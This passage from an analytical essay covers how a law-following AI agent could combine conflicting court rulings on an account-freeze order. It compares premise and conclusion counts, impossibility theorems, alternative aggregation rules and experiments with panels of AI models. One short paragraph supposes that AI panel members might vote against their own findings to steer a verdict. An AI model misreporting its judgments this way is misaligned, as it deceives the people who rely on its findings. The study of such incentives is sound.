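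These are averages over all the rulings the courts might give, but the agent knows how they actually ruled. In the freeze order table, two courts accept A and one rejects it. If the agent started with even odds on A, the two opposing votes cancel out and the remaining vote raises the probability of A to 0.7. The same is true of B. The order is therefore lawful with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which gives the agent a very slight reason to refuse. If it had started 80 percent confident in each premise, the same rulings would raise its confidence in each to about 90 percent, and the probability that the order is lawful would be 0.82. It should then carry out the order unless wrongful obedience is more than about 4.4 times as bad as wrongful refusal.

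In this model, the courts' verdicts add no information once the agent knows their findings on each premise. The probability that the order is lawful depends on the margin by which the courts accept each premise and on how likely that premise was at the start, and neither count uses all of that information. This probability also falls quickly as premises are added. If an order depended on three premises, each accepted by 2 to 1, and the agent started with even odds on each, the order would be lawful with probability only 0.34.

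Under a disjunctive test, the figures are the same but "lawful" and "unlawful" swap roles. If neither the banking statute nor the emergency statute covers the freeze, counting premises leads to a correct refusal 61.5 percent of the time, compared with 48.5 percent for counting conclusions. If exactly one statute covers it, the freeze is correctly carried out 83.1 percent of the time when premises are counted and 88.6 percent when conclusions are. Counting premises is therefore the better choice for this kind of order if the designer mainly fears wrongful obedience.

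### Larger panels

The near-tie disappears as the number of authorities grows. The next table keeps p at 0.7 and the test conjunctive.

| Number of authorities | Lawful order: premise count is right | Lawful order: conclusion count is right | One premise fails: premise count is right | One premise fails: conclusion count is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.5% | 48.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| 11 | 85.0% | 47.3% | 92.8% | 98.5% |
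| 101 | over 99.9% | 42.0% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Adding authorities makes the conclusion count worse at recognizing lawful orders. Each authority has only a 49 percent chance of getting both premises right, so as the number of authorities grows, the share of "lawful" votes is more likely to be close to 49 percent, and therefore below half. But adding authorities helps on each separate premise, because each authority has a 70 percent chance of getting it right.

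List proves that if both premises are true and p is between 0.5 and about 0.707, the level at which p² is one half, the conclusion count's chance of being right falls to zero as the panel grows. Above that level, both counts approach certainty. When at least one premise is false, both counts also approach certainty, and the conclusion count gets there faster. With more premises, the authorities must be more accurate for the conclusion count to work. For k premises, p must exceed the kth root of one half, which is about 0.79 for three premises and 0.87 for five.

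A split panel shows why size helps the premise count. Suppose eleven courts accept each premise by 7 to 4, but fewer than six accept both. The two counts disagree, just as they do with three courts. But each premise now leads by three votes instead of one, so an agent that started with even odds should be about 93 percent sure of each premise and 86 percent sure that the order is lawful. In the model, confidence in a premise depends on how many votes it leads by, so it is higher here than with three courts, even though 7 to 4 is a smaller share of the votes than 2 to 1.

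An agent will seldom have eleven separate rulings on the same order, let alone 101. The convergence results strongly support counting premises in a referendum or a very large committee, but only weakly support it for an agent with three rulings.

### How often the counts disagree

If three authorities answer both questions by tossing coins, the probability of the paradox is 6/64, or 9.4 percent. With p at 0.7 and a lawful order, it is 13.0 percent. If each authority is about equally likely to hold the view of Court 1, Court 2 or Court 3, it is about 22 percent. List calculates that, under this last assumption, the probability reaches 62 percent with eleven authorities and 91 percent with 31.

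In large groups, a small difference in members' chances of accepting both premises can greatly change the probability of a paradox. List compares a group whose members each have a 49 percent chance of accepting both premises with one in which the chance is 51 percent. In both groups, each member has a 20 percent chance of accepting only A and a 20 percent chance of accepting only B. With three members, the probability of a paradox is about 12 percent in both groups. With 1,501 members, it is 78 percent in the first group and 22 percent in the second.

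By the same method, List argues that the paradox threatens large groups more than Condorcet's voting cycles do. If members are only slightly better than chance, cycles become rarer as the group grows, while the paradox becomes almost certain when all the premises are true. He cites a study of a 1990 California referendum on three environmental proposals, in which fewer than 6 percent of the sampled voters supported the exact combination of results that won. This is only suggestive, because the voters were not asked about a conclusion that depended on the three results.

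List's results left some cases open, including the one in which every pattern of answers is equally likely. His calculations suggested that the probability then settles at about 25 percent, and Liu and Xia (2021) proved in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* that it does not vanish. Their model also lets authorities differ. An imagined adversary chooses each authority's probabilities for the possible patterns of answers from a fixed set, and random noise then produces the actual answers. The adversary can choose any combination, so the authorities' underlying views can be correlated, but the noise must be independent.

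Liu and Xia ask how likely the adversary can make the paradox as the number of authorities, n, grows. They find that the paradox can be impossible, or its probability can shrink exponentially, shrink in proportion to 1/√n, or stay above some fixed level. The 1/√n case requires a conclusion that depends on only one premise, so it cannot arise for the freeze order. If every authority has a 64 to 70 percent chance of accepting both premises, the probability shrinks exponentially. If the adversary can only choose between random answers and a close three-way split like the freeze order's, the probability stays above a fixed level whatever the adversary does.

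This result implies that when an agent has many authorities and a clear majority of them accept the whole test, the counts will almost always agree. If support for the premises comes from different authorities, adding more authorities will not make the counts more likely to agree. But the theorem gives rates of growth, not the probability for three courts, and Liu and Xia note that a shortage of data has limited empirical work. The twelve Supreme Court cases described earlier do not make up for that shortage.

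### Being right for the right reasons

A count can give the right verdict by accident. Suppose a statute allows the freeze but the group had no notice. A majority that thinks the group had proper notice and the statute does not apply will correctly refuse the order, although it is wrong about both premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore distinguish reaching the right conclusion from reaching it *for the right reasons*, which requires the right answer on every premise.

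By this stricter standard, List reports, the premise count is always at least as good. It succeeds when a majority is right on each premise, even if the majorities differ, while the conclusion count succeeds only if the same majority is right on every premise. With three authorities and p at 0.7, the premise count succeeds 61.5 percent of the time and the conclusion count 48.5 percent, whether or not the order is lawful. When one premise fails, the conclusion count gives the right verdict 88.6 percent of the time, but about 40 of those percentage points come from cases in which no majority is right about both premises.

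Whether a correct verdict also needs correct reasons depends on what happens afterward. If an agent handles a single order and then shuts down, the correct verdict is enough. But if an agent refuses the freeze for lack of a statute when the real defect is the notice, the government may spend months asking the legislature for a new statute when a letter would have been enough. The agent may also approve the next freeze with the same defective notice. List notes that lawyers in the common law tradition and supporters of deliberative democracy have reason to prefer the stricter standard, while someone who cares only about outcomes does not.

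The jury model also assumes that authorities vote according to their own findings. *Premise-based versus outcome-based information aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2015) compares the two methods for voters who share a goal but vote strategically. A calculation with three courts shows how a voter who wants only the correct verdict can end up voting against her own view.

Suppose each court starts out 75 percent confident in each premise, and the courts decide by counting conclusions. Court 2 finds that a statute allows the freeze but that there was no notice. If p is 0.7, the order has a 0.49 probability of being lawful on Court 2's own evidence, so the court would vote "unlawful". But its vote changes the result only if the other two courts split, which means one of them accepted both premises. Given such a split, the probability that the order is lawful is 0.61, so Court 2 makes the right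 verdict more likely by voting "lawful".

Courts that rule at different times, for different parties, have little reason to think this way. A panel of AI models that knows a majority will decide might do so, and the designer can reduce the temptation by asking for findings on A and B without explaining how the agent will combine them. (Authorities that want a particular verdict whatever the law says are a more serious problem.)

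### Courts that make the same mistakes

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the model. Courts that rule on the same freeze often read the same government brief, and a later court can read the earlier opinions. If the government wrongly claims that it mailed the notice and nobody challenges the claim, three courts may all find that the group had notice, but their agreement is no better evidence than the claim itself.

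Shared errors make the premise count less reliable and reduce its advantage over the conclusion count. Suppose that on each premise there is a 50 percent chance that every court follows the same influential opinion, which is right 70 percent of the time. Otherwise the courts judge the premise independently, each with the same 70 percent accuracy. The majority on a premise is then right at most 85 percent of the time, however many courts rule. A very large panel would recognize a lawful order about 72 percent of the time by counting premises and 47 percent of the time by counting conclusions. If the courts always judged independently, those figures would approach 100 percent and zero.

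A single court's answers can also depend on each other. A court that studies a case carefully may get both the statute and the notice right, while a careless court gets both wrong. List shows that if each authority is right about one premise exactly when it is right about the other, the two counts always agree and the paradox cannot occur. With three courts and p at 0.7, both counts would then recognize a lawful order 78.4 percent of the time. Such links between a court's answers improve the conclusion count, whereas copying between courts reduces the value of having several courts.

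Nobody can check the correct answers to the questions on which courts disagree, so it is hard to measure how often courts make the same mistake. An agent can at least look for signs of copying. If Court 3 adopted Court 1's analysis of notice without discussing the evidence, the agent should treat the two findings as closer to one vote than two.

### Panels of AI models

A designer could also have a panel of several AI models judge the premises, especially when few courts have ruled. Researchers do have answer keys for AI models, and recent experiments have tested whether the models' errors are independent.

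*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions reviewed by legal experts. In one part of the test, the models answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model got 90.5 percent right, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. The majority vote got some of these questions wrong because the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

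Some of these shared errors came from the questions. Several of the hardest questions referred to a document that the models did not have, and another depended on a ruling from after their training. One had a wrong figure in an answer option. Courts can likewise make the same mistake as each other when they all rely on an incomplete record, and adding another court with that record does not solve the problem.

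A simple majority vote was right more often than the best single member of the panel in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei, 2026). The models were given articles of the Japanese Civil Code and asked whether a statement from the bar examination followed from them. The panel had nine members, each combining a model from one of three families with a set of instructions. On 258 validation questions, the majority vote got 91.9 percent right and the best member got 84.9 percent.

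| | Average member | Best member | Majority vote | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues, 15 models | 75% | 90.5% | 84.3% | about 98% |
| Alshehri and colleagues, nine members | 83% | 84.9% | 91.9% | about 99% |

The averages and the last column are calculated from the published scores. In both studies, the vote scored higher than the average member but well below what it could have scored if the members' errors had been independent. It beat the best member only in the Japanese study, where the members were about equally good. In the Colombian study, the members' scores ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 percent, so many weak models could outvote a strong one. When scores vary that much, a designer who knows which model is best should use its answer, but the ranking has to come from earlier tests because nobody can score the models on the order being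 judged.

The Japanese result should also be discounted somewhat, because Alshehri and colleagues chose the nine members by searching for the best combination on the same 258 questions. On 82 new questions, the vote was still right 93.9 percent of the time, and more elaborate versions reached 96.3 percent. But when the panel worked from articles found by a search program, some of them irrelevant, the vote got 86.6 percent and a single model got 91.5 percent. Alshehri and colleagues think the irrelevant articles made the weaker members less accurate.

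Variety among the models helped. Pairs from different families disagreed on 17.5 percent of the questions, compared with 11.4 percent for pairs from the same family. The best panel made from one model with three sets of instructions scored 87.2 percent, almost five points less than the mixed panel. Yet all nine members of the mixed panel gave the same wrong answer to one test question, which depended on the difference between "all" and "any". Statutes often make distinctions of that kind, and a unanimous vote would have given an agent no warning of the error.

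These experiments counted final answers. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that also counts the steps behind them. Four models each wrote three lines of reasoning for every question. Another model broke the twelve lines into steps, recorded which steps supported which, and merged steps that meant the same thing. The weight of a basic fact is the share of lines that state it. The weight of an inference is that same share multiplied by the average weight of its best-supported set of premises. For example, an inference that appears in eight of the twelve lines, from premises with an average weight of 0.5, has a weight of about 0.33. The method then picks the answer with the highest weight.

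Across seven sets of questions on law, science, medicine, stories and logic, this method got 69.4 percent right and a majority vote on answers got 69.0 percent. On 272 questions about U.S. tax statutes, the scores were 86.8 and 85.9 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clearest gain was on tied votes, which made up about 5 percent of all questions. On those, the method was right 49.4 percent of the time and a random choice was right 40.9 percent of the time. The method used about four times as much computation as voting, and it did worse than voting when a weaker model extracted the steps.

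An agent could therefore use agreement on reasons to break a tie, but this experiment gives little support for using it in place of a vote on answers. The method can also mislead when several good arguments lead to the same answer. In the logic questions, where a statement could be true, false or uncertain, different lines of reasoning often reached "uncertain" for different reasons. On those questions, the method turned nine correct majority answers into wrong ones and corrected only one. Similarly, Court 2 and Court 3 both reject the freeze order, but on different grounds. A method that rewards shared reasons would give less weight to "unlawful", even though either reason is enough to make the order unlawful.

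The method also does not solve correlated error. Parulekar and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake made by several models gains weight just as a correct step does. In one tax question, eight of the twelve lines wrongly assumed that a woman named Alice was the taxpayer. The method still kept the other four lines' reasoning visible, so a person checking the result could find the step where the lines disagreed.

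A vote on steps works only if the panel members are answering the same questions. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked panels of models to find faulty steps in long answers to mathematical problems. When a majority had to flag exactly the same step, the panels caught only 38 to 63 percent of the faulty steps, because models often flagged the same problem at different steps. Letting the models discuss what they found worked much better. Even with three runs of a single model, discussion raised the score to 82.3, from 69.3 for the best single run. The score is out of 100 and combines catching faulty steps with leaving sound ones alone.

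Discussion can bring out an error that only one member noticed, but it also ends the members' independence, so the agent should record their answers before the discussion starts. This was a test of finding mistakes in mathematics, where omissions are the main difficulty. It does not show that three runs of one model would correct a shared misreading of a statute.

None of the four studies gave models a fixed list of legal premises and then compared counting their answers on each premise with counting their verdicts. A designer could run that test on past orders whose legality a higher court has since settled. Each model would answer the same questions about the statute and the notice before giving its verdict. The designer could then measure how often each count was right and check whether the models were wrong about the same premise.

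## Why no counting rule meets every requirement

Each of the two counts has a flaw, so a designer may hope for another rule that has neither. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet a short set of demands that each look reasonable. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, restates the demands:

- The rule works on every profile in which each authority answers all the questions without contradicting itself.
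- The rule accepts each proposition or its opposite, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from its own answers.
- All authorities count equally, so the result stays the same if two courts swap rulings.
- Whether the rule accepts a proposition depends only on which authorities accept it, and in the same way for every proposition.

The theorem covers any agenda that contains two separate propositions and the claim that both are true. The agenda for the freeze order is of this kind, because the order is lawful exactly when A and B both hold.

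The freeze order table is enough to prove the theorem for three courts. If the rule treats all courts equally and all propositions alike, its verdict on a proposition can depend only on how many courts accept it. Two courts accept A, two accept B, and two accept "the order is unlawful", so the rule must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept their opposites, since it has to answer every question. It then accepts that no statute allows the freeze, that the group had no notice and that the order is lawful, which is also a contradiction.

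Adding more courts does not solve the problem. Adding one court that accepts both conditions and one that rejects both gives each side of every question one more vote, so the same argument works for five, seven or any larger odd number of courts. With an even number, a tie on A is enough to cause the problem, because A and its opposite then have equal support and the rule must accept both or neither.

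This argument does not depend on majority voting, so changing the threshold does not avoid the problem. The premise-based rule avoids it by treating lawfulness differently from A and B, and the conclusion-based rule avoids it by leaving A and B unanswered.

### When weaker demands still clash

The demand for equal treatment of propositions is the easiest to give up. Mongin thinks its only merit is technical convenience, since it ignores what the propositions mean. Later theorems mostly replace it with *independence*, which requires only that the answer to each question depend on the authorities' answers to that question. They also replace equal votes with the weaker demand that the rule not be a *dictatorship*, which copies one authority's answers on every profile. Many also require the rule to respect unanimity by accepting whatever all the authorities accept.

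Whether these weaker demands clash depends on how closely the agenda connects its propositions. Following work by Nehring and Puppe, Dokow and Holzman identified the agendas on which only a dictatorship meets these demands when there are three or more authorities. A *minimal inconsistent set* is a set of propositions that cannot all be true together but becomes consistent if any one is dropped. Only a dictatorship is possible if the agenda satisfies two conditions. First, some minimal inconsistent set becomes consistent when two of its members are reversed. Second, a chain of inferences leads from any proposition on the agenda to any other, where each inference may use other agenda propositions as extra premises.

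The freeze order avoids this result when the two-part test is settled law. A, B and "unlawful" form a minimal inconsistent set, and reversing A and B makes the set consistent. But the chains of inference run in only one direction, because a "no" answer leads only to more "no" answers. Lack of notice implies that the order is unlawful, and if the order is unlawful although a statute allows it, notice must have been missing.

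Mongin gives a rule that uses this gap. The agent follows the courts when they are unanimous and answers "no" to any question on which they split. For the freeze order, it finds that there was no statute or notice and that the order was unlawful. The rule produces consistent answers to every question, but it lets any one court veto any order. The agent would also tell the government that neither condition was met, although two of the three courts accepted each one.

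A threshold below unanimity would not work if each question has a fixed threshold and must get an answer. If condition A could pass despite one dissent, condition B might get exactly the votes it needs while the only court that rejects A is one of B's supporters. Both conditions would then pass, so "lawful" would also have to pass, with one vote fewer than B needs. If the courts that accept both conditions kept their votes and all the others rejected both, "lawful" would have as many votes as before and still pass, but B would lose a vote and fail.

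Under a disjunctive test, the result of the corresponding rule is "yes" unless every court says "no". If either of two statutes is enough, the agent would freeze the accounts even when only one court accepted one of them.

If the courts also disagree about the two-part test and the agent puts the test on the agenda, the only rule that meets the standard theorem's requirements is dictatorship, which means the agent must pick one court and follow it on every question. That is reasonable if the chosen court is a supreme court, but among courts of equal rank it lets whoever picks the court control the outcome.

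Mongin doubts that this version describes law correctly. In elementary logic, "the order is lawful if and only if A and B hold" is automatically true when the order is unlawful and B is false. A court that finds no notice and holds the order unlawful would therefore contradict itself if it rejected the two-part test. But a court might reject the test because it thinks a freeze also requires an emergency. Mongin recommends a logic of conditionals in which that position is consistent, and under that logic the theorem no longer implies a dictatorship.

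Simple majority voting among an odd number of authorities is always consistent if no minimal inconsistent set has more than two members, but it can be inconsistent otherwise. The condition holds in the earlier case, where a supreme court had settled the statute question and only notice remained open.

### Raising the threshold

In *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, written for multi-agent systems researchers, Slavkovik (2016) argues that aggregation is still possible despite the impossibility theorems, because many imperfect rules remain to choose from. For a law-following agent, the choice depends on which requirement it can best do without.

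The authorities could leave some questions unanswered. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies rules that accept a proposition only if enough members accept it. The threshold can differ between propositions, and Dietrich and List work out which thresholds various standards of rationality require.

When every proposition needs the same number of votes, a safe threshold can be derived as follows. Let n be the number of courts, m the votes needed and z the size of the largest minimal inconsistent set. An accepted proposition has at most n − m courts against it, so for any z accepted propositions, at most z(n − m) courts reject one or more of them. If z(n − m) < n, at least one court accepts all z. Since each court is consistent, the agent's answers are consistent too. This condition is equivalent to m > n − n/z.

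With the two-part test fixed, z is 3, so three courts must be unanimous and nine courts need seven votes. Each extra condition adds one to z. Under a test with eight conditions, nine courts would have to be unanimous on every question.

The three courts in the freeze order case don't all agree on any question, so a unanimity rule gives the agent no answers. The agent still has to freeze the accounts or leave them alone, and which it does depends on its default. One court can block any order if the agent refuses by default, and one favorable ruling is enough for an order to be carried out if the agent obeys by default.

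Whether a unanimity rule is cautious depends on what the agent does by default when the courts disagree, as the accuracy model from the previous section shows. If each of three courts is right about each premise 70 percent of the time, an agent that refuses by default carries out about 12 percent of lawful orders and 1 percent of orders that fail on one premise. An agent that obeys by default carries out about 87 percent of lawful orders, but also 51 percent of those that fail on one premise.

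High thresholds can also block an obvious inference. Suppose nine courts accept A by 7 to 2 and B by 7 to 2, with different dissenters on each. Both premises pass, but "lawful" gets only five votes and falls short of the threshold. The agent can still infer that the order is lawful without contradicting the accepted answers, because anything that follows from consistent answers is consistent with them. However, it would then carry out an order that only five of the nine courts uphold.

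### Settling the questions in order

The agent could instead answer the questions one at a time, with earlier answers constraining later ones. Dietrich and List also consider such sequential rules. In the simplest version, the agent follows the majority on each question unless its earlier answers have already settled it.

| Question the agent asks last | A: a statute allows the freeze | B: the group had notice | Is the order lawful? |
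|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | yes | yes | yes |
| Notice | yes | no | no |
| Statute | no | yes | no |

The last question always gets an answer that two of the three courts reject. If that question is lawfulness, the result is the premise-based verdict. Otherwise the agent refuses, and the order of the questions determines whether it tells the government that the notice was defective or that there was no statute.

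List's *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* (2004) proves that groups cannot avoid path-dependence under some conditions, and notes that it gives power to whoever sets the sequence of questions. The sequence could also be an accident of timing. If an agent treats each question as closed once three courts have ruled on it, the agent's verdict becomes path-dependent in the way that Post and Salop criticize in courts.

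The designer can prevent this by fixing the order in advance, but for the two-part test that amounts to choosing between the two counts. The verdict is the premise-based one if the courts are asked about lawfulness last, and the conclusion-based one if they are asked about it earlier. The sequence adds only a consistent set of reasons, one of which a majority of the courts may reject.

### The nearest consistent answer

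Under some rules, the agent answers all the questions together. Computer scientists developed *distance-based* rules to merge conflicting sets of beliefs, and Mongin reports that several writers have recommended them for judgment aggregation. The agent lists every consistent set of answers, measures how far each one is from the courts' rulings, and picks the nearest. A simple way to measure the distance is to count the questions on which a set differs from each court's rulings and add up the counts.

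| Candidate answer | Distance from Court 1 | Distance from Court 2 | Distance from Court 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute, notice, lawful | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Statute, no notice, unlawful | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| No statute, notice, unlawful | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No statute, no notice, unlawful | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three candidates tie for nearest. The order to freeze the accounts is lawful under one of them and unlawful under the other two. That two-to-one count is not a good reason to refuse the order, since it arises only because there are more ways to fail a two-part test than to pass it.

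The tie also depends on giving the verdict the same weight as each premise. If a disagreement about lawfulness counts for slightly less than one about A or B, the "lawful" candidate wins alone. If it counts for slightly more, the two "unlawful" candidates in the middle rows win. Whoever sets the weights is therefore still choosing between counting premises and counting conclusions, but fewer people are likely to notice.

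Distance-based rules give up independence in exchange for consistency. Suppose seven courts rule on a freeze. Three accept only the statute, two accept only the notice, and two accept both. The nearest consistent answer is that a statute allows the freeze but the group had no notice, although the courts accept notice by 4 to 3. If the two courts that rejected the statute then accept it, the nearest answer becomes "lawful", and the agent's finding on notice changes from "no" to "yes", although no court has changed its view of the notice.

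Mongin sees an argument for giving up independence, since counting each question separately ignores people's reasons for their answers. But independence protects against some kinds of manipulation. Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for rules that cannot be manipulated in a separate 2007 article. Without independence, an official who receives a refusal may also find it hard to accept that the finding on notice depended on votes about a statute.

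The method of Camps and colleagues also gives up independence but does not use distances. The agent first sets its degree of belief in each proposition to the share of courts that accept it. For each inference, it then raises belief in the conclusion, if needed, to the level of the least believed premise. The agent repeats this step until nothing changes, then accepts each proposition it believes more strongly than its opposite.

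In the freeze order case, belief in A and in B starts at two thirds, so belief in "lawful" rises from one third to two thirds, which equals the belief in "unlawful". The same step raises belief in "no statute" and "no notice" to two thirds, so the method leaves every question undecided. Camps and colleagues prove that their method is always consistent and follows the majority whenever the majority is consistent. It also respects unanimity on any single question.

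The method gives an answer when the majorities differ in size. In the earlier example with five courts and three conditions, each condition passed by 4 to 1 and the order failed by 3 to 2. Belief in "lawful" rises to 80 percent and belief in "unlawful" stays at 60 percent, so the agent carries out the order. The distance-based rule also gives "lawful" here. Both methods can therefore lead an agent to carry out an order that most courts consider unlawful, because the courts agreed more on the conditions than on the verdict.

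Mongin's most drastic alternative is to replace yes-or-no judgments with probabilities. The same kinds of demands then allow reasonable ways of combining opinions, although stronger demands rule them out again. Courts do not publish how confident they are in each finding, so an agent that uses probabilities must estimate them, and it still needs a cut-off for when to obey.

### Courts that line up

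List avoids the impossibility by no longer requiring the rule to work on every profile. A profile has *unidimensional alignment* if the authorities can be placed in a single line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of authorities, the one in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority's answers match that authority's and must be consistent. With an even number, the majority accepts whatever the middle two both accept, and the questions on which they differ are ties.

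List proves that on these profiles, majority voting on each proposition is the only rule that meets the other requirements, with an allowance for ties. The middle authority is not a dictator, because a different set of rulings may put a different authority in the middle.

The three courts in the freeze order case cannot be arranged in a line so that, on every question, those answering yes are all on one side and those answering no are all on the other. In such a line, a court that is alone on a question must be at one end. Court 1 alone holds the order lawful, Court 2 alone finds no notice, and Court 3 alone finds no statute. All three would have to be at an end, which is impossible because a line has only two ends.

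Under the settled two-part test, alignment fails exactly when at least one court accepts both conditions, at least one accepts only A and at least one accepts only B. With three courts, this happens only in a doctrinal paradox, but with more courts it can happen without one. For example, if seven of nine courts accept both conditions and the other two each reject a different one, the courts are not aligned, but the majorities are consistent. List acknowledges that alignment is sufficient but not necessary for consistent majorities.

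He suggests that the line might run from most liberal to most conservative, with a different cut-off for each proposition. For the freeze order, the line might instead run from the courts that trust the executive most to those that trust it least. The most trusting courts would accept both conditions, the least trusting would reject both, and those in between would all reject the same one.

There is little reason to expect this alignment among courts ruling on the freeze order. Whether the statute covers the freeze is a question of interpretation, while whether the group had notice may depend on mailing records, so a court's answer to one is little guide to its answer to the other. List thinks that agreeing on a shared dimension can bring about alignment, but coordinate courts do not meet to agree on one. He does not test his condition on real courts.

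The Supreme Court cases described earlier are mixed evidence on whether judges line up. The justices did not line up in *Tidewater*, *Hein* or *Union Gas*, but scholars discuss those cases because the majorities conflicted. In *Learning Resources*, the justices line up if the questions are whether the ordinary meaning of the statute rules out the tariffs and whether the justice relied on the major questions doctrine. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson stand in the middle, between the three who relied on the doctrine and the three dissenters. The Court's usual political order would put them at one end, so even when judges line up, a designer may not be able to predict the order.

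An agent can therefore check for alignment after it has coded the rulings. If the courts are aligned and their number is odd, the agent can follow the majority on every question and name a court that agrees with all of its answers. If they aren't aligned, the order may be a difficult one that needs another rule.

### Premise counts and unanimous verdicts

A designer who prefers to count votes on each premise might want only one safeguard, that the agent follow the courts whenever they all agree on the verdict. In *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and Mongin (2010) ask when a rule can do both. They study rules that decide each premise using only the authorities' views on that premise, and that adopt any view on a premise or conclusion that all the authorities share.

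The earlier examples showed that the ordinary premise count has this safeguard with two conditions and a settled test, but can lose it with three conditions. It can also lose the safeguard with two conditions if the courts disagree about the test.

| | A: a statute allows the freeze | B: the group had notice | Is the two-part test correct? | Is the order lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
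| Court 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Court 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 3 to 0 |

Court 1 thinks a freeze also needs an emergency and that there was none. An agent that counted the statute, the notice and the test as premises would freeze the accounts against every court's verdict.

Dietrich and Mongin prove that a different counting rule cannot always fix this. When the premises are connected closely enough, every rule of the kind they study is a dictatorship on the premises. If the rule may leave questions open, it can also be an *oligarchy*, which accepts a premise only when every member of a fixed group accepts it. In elementary logic, the theorem applies when the test is itself one of the premises. It does not apply to an order with three conditions and a settled test, because finding that one condition fails implies nothing about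 the others. But a variant of the theorem shows that even in this case, a rule that treats all the premises and their opposites alike, as majority voting does, can respect unanimous verdicts only if it is a dictatorship.

The two papers differ on how serious this is. In 2010, Dietrich and Mongin called the doctrinal paradox a deep obstacle to collective judgment. In his 2012 survey, Mongin still thought premise counting had an irreparable democratic weakness, but he pointed out that the theorem applies to the standard contract case only under a dubious logical model of legal doctrine. The milder view fits the freeze order better, as long as the order's two-part test is settled.

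For longer tests, a designer can keep the safeguard by making it harder for a condition to pass than to fail. Suppose each of k conditions needs t of n votes and otherwise counts as unmet. If they all pass, the courts have cast at most k(n − t) rejections in total. When that number is below n, at least one court has rejected nothing and so upholds the order. With three courts, a majority on each condition is enough for a two-condition test, but a three-condition test needs unanimity on each. With nine courts and three conditions, each condition needs seven votes, so three courts can block an order that the other six uphold.

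The agent could also use an ordinary premise count and refuse whenever every court holds the order unlawful. This is easy to program and prevents the worst result, but the agent would then refuse an order after finding that it met every condition.

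## How authorities can steer the result

All of these rules count the authorities' answers whether or not they are sincere. An authority that cares more about the verdict than about accurate findings can exploit this by giving false answers, and the premise-based rule makes it easy. In the freeze order case, the premise count gives "lawful" although Court 3 thinks no statute allows the freeze. Suppose Court 3 also falsely denies that the group had notice. Condition B then fails by 2 to 1, and the agent refuses the order. Court 2 could get the same result by falsely denying that a statute allows the freeze.

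| What the courts report | Statute | Notice | Premise-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three report honestly | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | lawful |
| Court 3 also denies notice | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 | unlawful |
| Court 2 also denies the statute | no, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | unlawful |
| Both do so | no, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 | unlawful |

Neither court needs to know what the other will do, because for a court that cares only about stopping the order, rejecting both conditions never gives a worse verdict than reporting honestly and sometimes gives a better one. The agent's explanation for refusing is also false. In the last row, it tells the government that the order had no statute behind it and came without notice, although two of the three courts actually accept each condition.

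With three courts and a settled two-part test, a single court can change the verdict this way on only six of the 64 possible profiles, the six that produce the doctrinal paradox. If two courts accept both conditions, the third cannot defeat either condition. If no court accepts both, at least one condition has already failed. In larger panels, misreporting also works only when the vote on the conditions and the vote on the verdict give different results, but one false report may not be enough. When eleven courts accept each condition by 7 to 4, two of them have to misreport the same condition, because one misreport would still leave a majority of 6 to 5.

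False findings push the premise count towards refusal when every condition must hold, but towards obedience under a disjunctive test, where one condition is enough. In the earlier case of two statutes, Court 1 thinks that only the banking statute covers the freeze. If it also claims that the emergency statute does, that claim wins 2 to 1 and the agent freezes the accounts. This weakens the option of requiring a majority-backed reason before the agent acts, because courts that favor the order can supply one by endorsing a ground they don't believe applies.

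### Opportunities and incentives

Dietrich and List analyze the same trick in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, using the example of a university committee deciding whether to give a candidate tenure. They separate the opportunity to manipulate, which depends only on the rule, from the incentive, which also depends on what the authorities want. A rule is *manipulable* if an authority that disagrees with the collective answer to some question could change that answer to its own by misreporting its judgments.

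They prove that a rule is safe from manipulation exactly when it meets the earlier independence requirement, meaning it settles each question separately, and is also *monotonic*, meaning an extra vote for an answer never causes the rule to drop that answer. Under such a rule, an authority can consider each question on its own, and an honest vote is the best it can do on each one.

A rule without independence is open to manipulation. For such a rule, there are two tables of rulings in which each court keeps the same answer to a particular question but the rule's answer to it differs. If we turn one table into the other by changing one court's rulings at a time, the rule's answer must flip at some step, even though the court whose rulings changed has kept its own answer to that question. That court agrees with one of the two results and disagrees with the other, so it can get the result it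 agrees with by choosing what to report. Court 3 is in this position because it answers "unlawful" in both of its possible reports, but the agent's verdict changes.

Suppose a rule must work on every profile, always give complete and consistent answers, and allow each question to go either way depending on the rulings. Dietrich and List prove that the only non-manipulable rule meeting these conditions is a dictatorship on agendas like the freeze order's, which include the two-part test itself as a question. Their result is closely related to the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* about elections, by which every rule for choosing among three or more candidates is either a dictatorship or open to strategic voting.

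Authorities can't steer the result by voting falsely under the conclusion-based rule, because it gives no answers on the premises. A court that thinks the order unlawful would only help the other side by voting "lawful". Supermajority rules prevent this kind of steering in a similar way, by leaving a question open when neither answer has enough votes.

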